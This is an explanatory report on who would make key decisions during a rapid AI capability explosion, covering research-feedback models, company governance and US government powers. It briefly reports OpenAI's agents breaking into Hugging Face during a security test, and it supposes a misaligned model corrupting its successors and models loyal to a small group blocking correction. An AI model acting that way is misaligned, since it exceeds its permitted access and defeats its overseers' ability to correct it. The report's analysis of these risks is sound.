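# Who Would Make the Key Decisions in a Rapid AI Capability Explosion?

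## What is an AI capability explosion, and which decisions would it force?

An AI capability explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems themselves, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Much of the literature calls it an intelligence explosion, following the mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time, now aim to create the starting condition for this process by having AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. AI systems already write most of these companies' code.

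At least at the start, people would still have to choose how far to let the process run. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect "an unprecedentedly rapid series of decisions" about training and deploying ever more capable systems. The paper's 22 authors include staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. How many people could take part in those choices depends on how fast the process runs and what it needs from the outside world.

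The related term "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, avoids it as a technical term because some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than an exponential or for development that needs no people. Some feedback clearly exists already, but Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, although the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

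### The feedback loop

Researchers at an AI company improve the algorithms, data and code behind its models. Suppose AI systems learn to do this work as well as the researchers. The company can then run as many copies as its chips allow, and the copies produce a better model, or an equally good one that costs less to run. When the company puts the new model to work on research, its workforce becomes larger, faster or more able, so the next improvement comes sooner and the cycle repeats.

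Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) a day. Models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's systems. Copies may also duplicate each other's work, so 20 million copies would not do as much useful research as 20 million people.

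Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort doubles software quality twice, and the better software supports a workforce four times as large. If r is one half, the same doubling of effort enlarges the workforce only about 1.4 times, and each round adds less than the one before. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates as long as r is above 1. Because computation has physical limits, r cannot stay above 1 forever.

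The formal version is short. Let A stand for software quality and E for research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find and λ how well extra researchers add to the work of those already there. Under full automation the researchers are the software, so E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The rate rises if λ exceeds β, and r is simply λ divided by β.

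Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Averaging across the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after 8.5 doublings, and nine successively shorter doublings would take 17 months. So about a year and a half after full automation, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

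That figure is better read as a worked example than as a forecast. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval around r extends well below 1, where no acceleration occurs. Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions in this debate shakier than most people realise. They measured research effort by the number of authors publishing in a field, in years when computing power was also growing rapidly. Their estimates may therefore overstate r by crediting researchers with gains that came from more computing power. Most estimates of r also leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, which biases them downward. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, even before considering regulation and conflict.

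### What could stop it

Chan and colleagues list four frictions. One is diminishing returns, which r already includes. As in drug development or agriculture, the easy discoveries come first, and sustaining the same rate of progress then takes more and more researchers. Eth and Davidson had argued earlier, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that the feedback could outweigh this effect.

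The most important friction may be a shortage of inputs, especially computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can substitute for computing power. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited evidence as showing that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs. Computing power is less of an obstacle if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle whether they can. Training data could also run short, since the supply of internet text is on course to be too small to sustain the current rate of progress after 2028. Models that learn from their own checked attempts can get around this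 shortage more easily in mathematics and coding than in biology.

Some research tasks may resist automation and delay everything that depends on them. Others take time, such as training a frontier model, which can take three months or more. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. Ord shows that growth cannot run off towards infinity unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the improvement in each round. Even without that, growth could be faster than exponential for a while. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for a different quantity, so the numbers are not comparable.) The generation time also matters for decision-making, because each round ends with a new model that somebody could decide not to use, and shorter rounds leave less time between these decisions.

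METR reviewed much the same obstacles, found no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. That conclusion seems right. Such an acceleration is a real possibility with very large consequences, which justifies planning for it even if the five-week figure is wrong.

### Three types of explosion, and how many hands each needs

AI could improve things besides software. Forethought distinguishes capability explosions by how much of the production chain the feedback loop has to include.

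| Type | What AI automates | Slowest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months, to train a model | about 50% | Owners of existing chips and algorithms |
| AI technology | Also the design of chips and chipmaking tools | Many months, to print new chips | about 75% | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers |
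| Full stack | Also mining, construction and chip factories | Years, to build factories | about 90% | Owners across much of the industrial base |

The leading company already has everything it needs for a software explosion. Because it would not depend on suppliers or foreign governments, power could become concentrated in one country or even one company. The United States is the most likely country because it has most of the world's AI computing power. An explosion that also depends on better chips would need firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, any of which could slow it by refusing to cooperate. A full-stack explosion would involve whoever can build quickly. Forethought names China and the Gulf states, and thinks authoritarian countries may have an advantage in such an explosion.

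The types of explosion further down the table are more likely and would concentrate power less. A software explosion is the least likely and would leave the fewest people in charge, but if it happened it would come first, because software is entirely digital and has the shortest delays. Forethought also describes a mixed path in which a software explosion raises effective computing power about a thousandfold, slows down, and gives way to a more gradual industrial explosion. On this path, a handful of people might make the early decisions and set the conditions under which a much wider group made the later ones.

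### The decisions

Eight decisions recur in accounts of how an explosion would unfold. Their order is approximate, and a company may face several at once or face the same one again with every new model.

1. Widen internal deployment, that is, let a new model do more work inside the company, often before any public release. OpenAI was already using GPT-6.2 Astra in this way when it released the model in November 2026 as its first to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the safety documentation that the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes. A company can switch a model off, but by then the model's code and data may be part of its successors. Ord warns that a single misaligned system, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could deliberately corrupt all the systems that follow.

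2. Scale up automated research, by giving AI systems more of the computing power and more of the judgement calls. Chan and colleagues expect people to lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems as they withdraw from the work. A company that later wanted its staff to take over again might find that they no longer could.

3. Tell the government. Officials cannot unlearn what they hear, and they may respond by demanding access or control. Silence is just as hard to undo, since it uses up months in which officials could have prepared. Much of the relevant information exists only inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or fail to specify what companies must report.

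4. Secure the model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and no one can call a stolen copy back. The protection therefore has to come before the theft, and it costs time. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 disclosed a delay of more than a month for this purpose, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the saved copies of its models, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra.

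5. Pause. A company can end a pause whenever it likes, but it cannot recover the lead time it has spent, meaning the period for which the leading developer could slow down before a rival caught up. Amodei wrote in October 2026, in a post that Tech Trenches quotes, that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Carrying on may be irreversible in a worse sense, if the next system turns out to be one that nobody can control.

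6. Release the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers; once it has published the weights, it cannot. Rivals can train on the outputs in either case. Holding a model back has lasting effects as well, because people with secret access to a far stronger system could, as Chan and colleagues point out, use it against existing institutions, for example by targeted persuasion of key officials.

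7. Set whom the models obey. Developers train models to put some people's instructions above others' and to refuse certain orders altogether. The choice looks technical while people still do most of the work of government and business. It stops looking technical once AI systems do that work, because seizing power would then take the cooperation of fewer people, and models loyal to a small group could help it to block any later correction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the related point that methods for shaping a model's behaviour matter much more once models can build their own successors.

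8. Use the models militarily, or negotiate with rivals. Chan and colleagues describe how a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, in cyberspace for instance, and how that prospect could tempt its rivals to strike first. An attack cannot be taken back. An offer to negotiate, for its part, loses much of its value once the other side believes that the leader is about to pull away.

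Speed makes all eight decisions harder. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course. Human thought and institutional schedules do not speed up with technology, so Forethought also describes the scenario as one where technology advances at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

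The comparison concerns technology in general, which could advance much more slowly than AI itself because physical experiments and supply chains take time. It applies more directly to decisions about AI development. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, a two-week pause would give up about twenty weeks of progress at today's rate, and a rival three months behind would trail by the equivalent of two and a half years. A choice that has little effect on a company's position today could then erase most of its lead, or give it a lead that no one else could close.

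### Formal power, effective power, veto and advice

Several people can influence any one of these decisions in quite different ways, as a pause in training at OpenAI shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

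Formal power is the legal right to make a decision, which here belonged to the company and those entitled to act for it. Effective power is the ability to determine what happens, with or without that right. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, automated detectors send the most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A few engineers on call can therefore stop a training run before a director has heard of it, but they learn only of problems that the detectors flag.

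A veto player is a person or body whose refusal can stop a decision, and who holds a veto depends on exactly what is being decided. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. According to the commentator Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump said no and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). A government can therefore block a joint slowdown by withholding that support, but a company can still slow down alone. Anthropic did so in November, when it moved the start of pretraining,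 the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from that month to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Advice informs a decision without binding anyone. Amodei's September plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators could advise a company to pause but could not force it to. The laws Amodei proposed in November would turn some of that advice into a veto by letting government agencies or authorised outsiders block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

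Critics of Anthropic's delay object that nobody outside the company controls it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked in September whether the AI industry should police itself, and noted that the company calling for a slower race was the one winning it. Tech Trenches adds that no outsider saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is complete. Tech Trenches credits only one external constraint, securities law. It reasons that the company probably did move a training run, because a false statement in a stock-market filing carries legal risk. Securities law can punish a company for misdescribing a pause to investors, but it gives nobody outside the company the power to begin, extend or end one.

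## Who decides inside the AI companies?

A company that can pause on its own still needs someone with the authority to order the pause. In an ordinary American corporation, the chief executive runs the business, so a decision such as whether to give a new model more of the research would reach the chief executive and senior staff first. Directors have influence mainly because they appoint and can remove the chief executive, and shareholders because they elect the directors. The five companies in the table have all changed this arrangement so that outside investors cannot win an important vote. The last column is based on safety frameworks that the companies published in 2024 and 2025 and revise often.

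| Company | Who can remove its head | Who holds the votes | Who signs off on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints every director | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from a safety group |
| Anthropic | The board | A trust, for most board seats; seven founders, for almost everything else | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
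| Google DeepMind | The management of its parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half | Internal safety councils |
| Meta | The board, whose members Mark Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg, with about 61% | Senior managers |
| xAI | The board of its parent, SpaceX | Elon Musk | Staff responsible for particular risks |

### Google, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind but has little formal protection, because it is a division of Alphabet. He answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to the board. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run Alphabet, but their shares carry ten votes each, and together they can outvote all other shareholders. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, internal councils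 review dangerous capabilities, and these reviews now also cover large internal deployments, not just public releases. Management created the councils and can reorganise them.

Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder, so directors who dismissed him could lose their seats at the next shareholder vote. Outside shareholders have rarely managed to change the company's course. Activists raised children's safety at annual meetings for years while Meta pushed back, and in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Meta's 2025 framework left the final judgement of a model's risk to senior managers, who work for Zuckerberg.

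Musk's position is similar. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and listed on the stock market in June. The Straits Times describes the listing as concentrating power with Musk, who is also chief executive. So Meta and xAI each have one person with the formal power to make the important decisions and most of the effective power. That person still needs staff and chips, but no colleague can legally veto his decisions.

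### Anthropic

Anthropic described its structure in its stock-market filing of 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Two special shares, which pay their holders nothing, carry most of the control. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this arrangement is meant to make directors weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests when the consequences reach far beyond the company. The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders. It carries "50.1% of the total voting power" on most questions put to shareholders, according to the filing, as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Issuing more ordinary shares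 does not dilute that percentage.

The trust elects a majority of the board, but it does not fully control one of the seats in that majority. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts four of the seven seats as the trust's, while La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* counts three. They differ over the seventh seat. The trust nominates its director, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders' 50.1% decides those elections. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is a founder and the sister of the chief executive,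 Dario Amodei.

The trustees could not dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this to TheWrap in 2023 for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus either. The trustees would need four directors to vote for the dismissal. They could fill their own three seats with people who agreed with them, but the fourth vote would have to come from a director whom the founders elected or from the seventh director, whom the founders can protect. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor interviewed by La Nación, doubts that the trust could remove a majority of the board.

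The founders cannot fill four seats alone either, so each side can keep the other from taking over the board. A deadlock would favour the chief executive, who stays in office unless a majority acts, and any decision the chief executive had already made, such as the delay to Anthropic's next training run in November 2026.

Power is spread more evenly among Anthropic's founders than at Meta or xAI. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so the others can outvote Dario Amodei. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven can direct the 50.1%. The two Amodeis would need two of Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah to join them. Benjamin Mann, who joined in January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, has no vote in Founder LLC.

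The trust's powers also depend partly on the people it is supposed to check. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) reports that in the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters, mostly in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity.

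The founders' control can end. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share and the employees' shares disappear and the trust would become much stronger. But the two periods together last 540 days, slightly longer than the 17 months it would take for progress to become ten times faster in the worked example based on Chan and colleagues' figures. An explosion that began while the founders were leaving could be far advanced before their votes expired. Even thezvi, who expects the trust to run the company eventually, sees it as a good governance body with no particular strength in AI safety.

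Decisions about individual models have stayed within the same small group. Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in October 2024, staff reported on what a new model could do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then judged whether it was close to a dangerous threshold and decided how to deploy it. Kaplan took over from McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer that month, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Both men and the chief executive are members of Founder LLC.

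Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The change leaves more to the judgement of whoever is in charge, because fewer decisions follow automatically from a rule.

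The trust gained some influence over this process in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The briefings make the trustees harder to surprise, but don't give them the power to veto internal deployment.

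Anthropic treats a rogue chief executive as a risk that companies should plan for. It recommends that once models can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up progress, AI companies should restrict the ability of all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on how the models may be used. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. This monitoring protects against a chief executive only if the alerts reach someone who can act on them without the chief executive's permission.

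### OpenAI

OpenAI's legal structure is simpler. When the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit that had governed it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director, as Fortune (2026) reports. Microsoft owned about 27% of the company after the conversion, slightly more than the Foundation, but could not choose the board. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. At the time of the conversion, nearly all of them, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the power to replace the company's directors was mostly held by those same directors.

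The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who served on the Foundation's board but not the company's and chaired the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which holds a veto on safety grounds. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and advises the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision. The committee can review that decision. Its clearest power is to stop a release, which matters less if the company keeps its strongest model for its own research, as it might in a capability explosion.

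### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

OpenAI is also the only one of the five companies whose board has dismissed a chief executive against the wishes of investors and most of the staff. At the time, the nonprofit's board had six members: the chief executive, Sam Altman; the president, Greg Brockman; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped to design.

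On Friday 17 November, these four directors dismissed Altman in a video call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company a few hours later. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no board seat and heard the news only minutes before the public did.

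By Saturday several senior researchers had resigned, and investors were pressing the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday Altman came to the office on a visitor's pass to negotiate. The talks failed that evening, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the company's third chief executive in three days. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

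On Monday, employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now publicly regretted it.

Late on Tuesday the two sides announced an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who owned valuable shares in the company.

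The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and a law firm that later reviewed the affair found they had acted within their discretion. But the directors could not make anyone work for them. If they had held out, they might have kept the legal entity and lost most of its researchers. Microsoft had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so staff who accepted its job offer could have continued the same work there, which made their threat to leave more serious than a threat simply to quit. Nobody knows how many would have gone, because the directors gave in before anyone had to choose.

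The crisis suggests that a board needs more than the right to dismiss the chief executive to protect the public. Fortune reports an argument that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety left. But the crisis does not prove that boards are powerless. The directors had given staff almost no explanation and had won over neither Microsoft nor the senior managers beforehand. A board with better evidence and more preparation might have kept enough support to survive.

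Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that week that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and spoke with Anthropic as it designed the trust, thought it could. Hadfield seems closer to the truth. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation both act by choosing directors. If those directors dismissed a popular chief executive, they would again need the researchers to stay.

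### The power of employees

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues that researchers matter more than chief executives because they are scarce. An accomplished AI technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but few people can improve on the best models, and training a replacement takes years. AI companies therefore have more to fear from resignations than other technology firms do. The essay cites staff who opposed military contracts, asked the US financial regulator to investigate their own company, and forced executives to create new oversight bodies.

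The essay also describes limits to this power. Perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because the leaders control the budgets for training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Others with similar ideas usually replace people who resign in frustration. The essay proposes giving staff a board seat or a works council, an elected body that management must consult. Anthropic's Class E shares are a modest step in this direction, though most of the votes go to employees who have pledged the most stock.

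The crisis at OpenAI is the best evidence that employees have real power, but it also shows that they need favorable conditions to use it. They agreed almost unanimously, had another employer waiting, and stood to lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed. They used their power to bring back a chief executive, which also served their financial interests. To stop a profitable training run, employees would have to act against those interests.

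In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That number is large for a public appeal but small compared with the workforce, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September. Signing also does not hurt a company unless the signatories are prepared to stop work. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei and other chief executives to support a slowdown in September, but the timing does not show that it caused their support.

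Automated AI research makes it more likely that researchers will lose power as AI advances, not gain it as the essay predicts. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. At that point, the company could keep working through a strike by those researchers. Their leverage is therefore probably greatest before an explosion and would shrink during one, unless they had already used it to win formal rights, such as board seats, that they would keep even if they became easy to replace.

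### Ten people on the inside

Most accounts of employee power assume a mass revolt. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, considers what a very small group could do without one. He imagines a company in a hurry whose leaders talk about AI risk but do not take misalignment seriously. Only ten employees are deeply worried about it. Like other staff, they can start projects without much permission, but they have little political capital. They keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them.

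That limits what they can do. They can gather evidence of danger to persuade others, add safety measures, and work on making a future model trustworthy enough to take over more of the research. Whatever they introduce must use few resources and not slow down their colleagues, who would otherwise have it removed. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's computing power, and thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk. Worried people outside the company could help by developing methods that the ten could adopt with few resources.

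The 3% figure drew objections. A colleague who had argued for it explained in the replies that ten people among about 1,000 researchers would suggest a share of 1%, but that the group might get more because some of its projects, such as monitoring how staff use the models, would be useful to the company for other reasons. A researcher with experience at Google thought 0.3% was more realistic, because a safety team needs less computing power than a team building new capabilities and the company would value its work less. Another reply pointed out that 3% of a frontier company's computing budget is an enormous sum to give to people working on a problem that the leadership does not care about.

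The difference would matter more in an explosion, because computing power could then be used to run AI researchers. If OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million of them, as Chan and colleagues estimate, a 3% share would give the ten people 600,000 and a 0.3% share would give them 60,000. Either would be a huge increase on ten, although the rest of the company would have at least 19.4 million. The researcher who proposed 0.3% still thought that useful safety work was possible with that share, but made a more basic objection in the same reply, which was that almost anything useful disrupts someone else's work. Even background monitoring gets in somebody's way, though perhaps not by much.

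What ten safety researchers can achieve also depends on who they are. Several people who replied doubted that ten chosen at random would achieve much, and the colleague who had defended the 3% agreed that at least some would need unusual persistence and political skill. People with those qualities may also have the best alternatives elsewhere. Shlegeris advises safety-minded staff not to leave a company that has very few of them, though this depends on their skills. Shlegeris also reports that most people who left AI companies over a lack of caution found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Others replied that about six people had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Resigning publicly can warn outsiders, but those who resign lose the access that made the warning possible, and a group of ten cannot lose many members and remain effective.

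The reply most relevant to a capability explosion describes the risk of a "company-inside-the-company". If AI systems did most of the work, a handful of trusted people could run the most advanced project in secret, perhaps because the leaders feared leaks or wanted to seize power. Companies already restrict information between teams, and the researcher with experience at Google added that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, even when nobody intends it. The ten might then be monitoring the wrong models. Their colleagues could still threaten to leave over the secret project, but only if they knew about it, and if their work was no longer needed, the project could continue after they left.

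## When could the US government take the decisions over?

The US government has strong powers over AI models that companies offer to the public, but much weaker powers over models that companies keep to themselves. In June 2026, officials cut off all users' access to a leading model in a single evening. But they have no clear legal power to stop an American company from using the same model for research. They might not even know about the research, because a company that can hide a project from its own staff can probably hide it from the government too.

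### The legal powers

Congress wrote none of the relevant laws with frontier AI in mind, so officials would have to stretch powers meant for factories, weapons exports and foreign enemies.

| Power | Who holds it | What it could do to an AI company | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president, who delegates it to departments | Put government orders first; demand information | Days to weeks |
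| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Cut off foreign users and foreign staff | Hours |
| Emergency economic powers | The president, usually through the Treasury | Block dealings that involve foreigners | Days |
| Classification | The president and authorised agencies | Keep government work secret and restrict who does it | Immediate for secrecy, months for staff clearances |
| Procurement | Each department, as a customer | Take away contracts and contractors' business | Days to weeks |

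The speeds are rough estimates, and they assume that the company obeys first and argues later.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first, so officials could claim time on a company's best model ahead of other customers. The president can also allocate materials and facilities to national defence. On a broad reading, that might include data centres, which would make this the closest thing in American law to a power over training runs. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make companies report on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025. The act also gives some protection from antitrust law to companies that make an approved agreement for national defence, which might remove one legal obstacle to a joint slowdown. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

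Export controls work faster because the Commerce Department can impose them by private letter. In an "is informed" letter, the department tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without consulting the public first. Just Security notes that the department uses these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the clearest fit for this rule, since they are the technology itself. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

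Export controls are one of the few government powers that can restrict a company's internal work. They could badly slow a company that depended on foreign researchers, but would have much less effect once AI systems had taken over those researchers' work.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the act an even weaker basis than export law for restricting access to a model, partly because Congress exempted "informational materials". The act might let a president cut off foreign customers or investors, but it seems unlikely to apply to an American company that trains a model with American staff and money on chips it already owns.

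Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. A company's own research usually doesn't qualify until the company takes on government work. An agency can then restrict that work to people with security clearances, which generally go only to US citizens and often take months to obtain. Procurement, the last power in the table, gives officials the same kind of leverage any customer has. They can also bar other contractors from using a company's products in government work.

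None of these powers amounts to taking over a company. President Truman tried that in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had needed authority from Congress. Nationalising an AI company without a new law would probably fail in court for the same reason. But if AI were advancing ten times as fast as it is today, 55 days would be enough for roughly 18 months of progress at today's pace. An unlawful seizure could therefore last long enough for the president to make the key decisions.

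Officials can also ask a company to do what they want. A request needs no legal basis, gives the company little to challenge in court, and can be made as soon as an official becomes worried. Companies have reason to agree because the officials hold other powers over them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the government's voluntary process, according to S&P Global (2026). Writers on AI policy call this kind of arrangement soft nationalisation, meaning government control of AI companies through contracts, rules, access and pressure rather than ownership.

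Congress could replace these improvised methods with a licensing law, courts can suspend an order, and states can sue or demand reports. All three matter, but they seldom act as fast as an official can by sending a letter.

### What officials would know

The federal government's main arrangement for seeing new models early comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It asked officials to design a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government communications, decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

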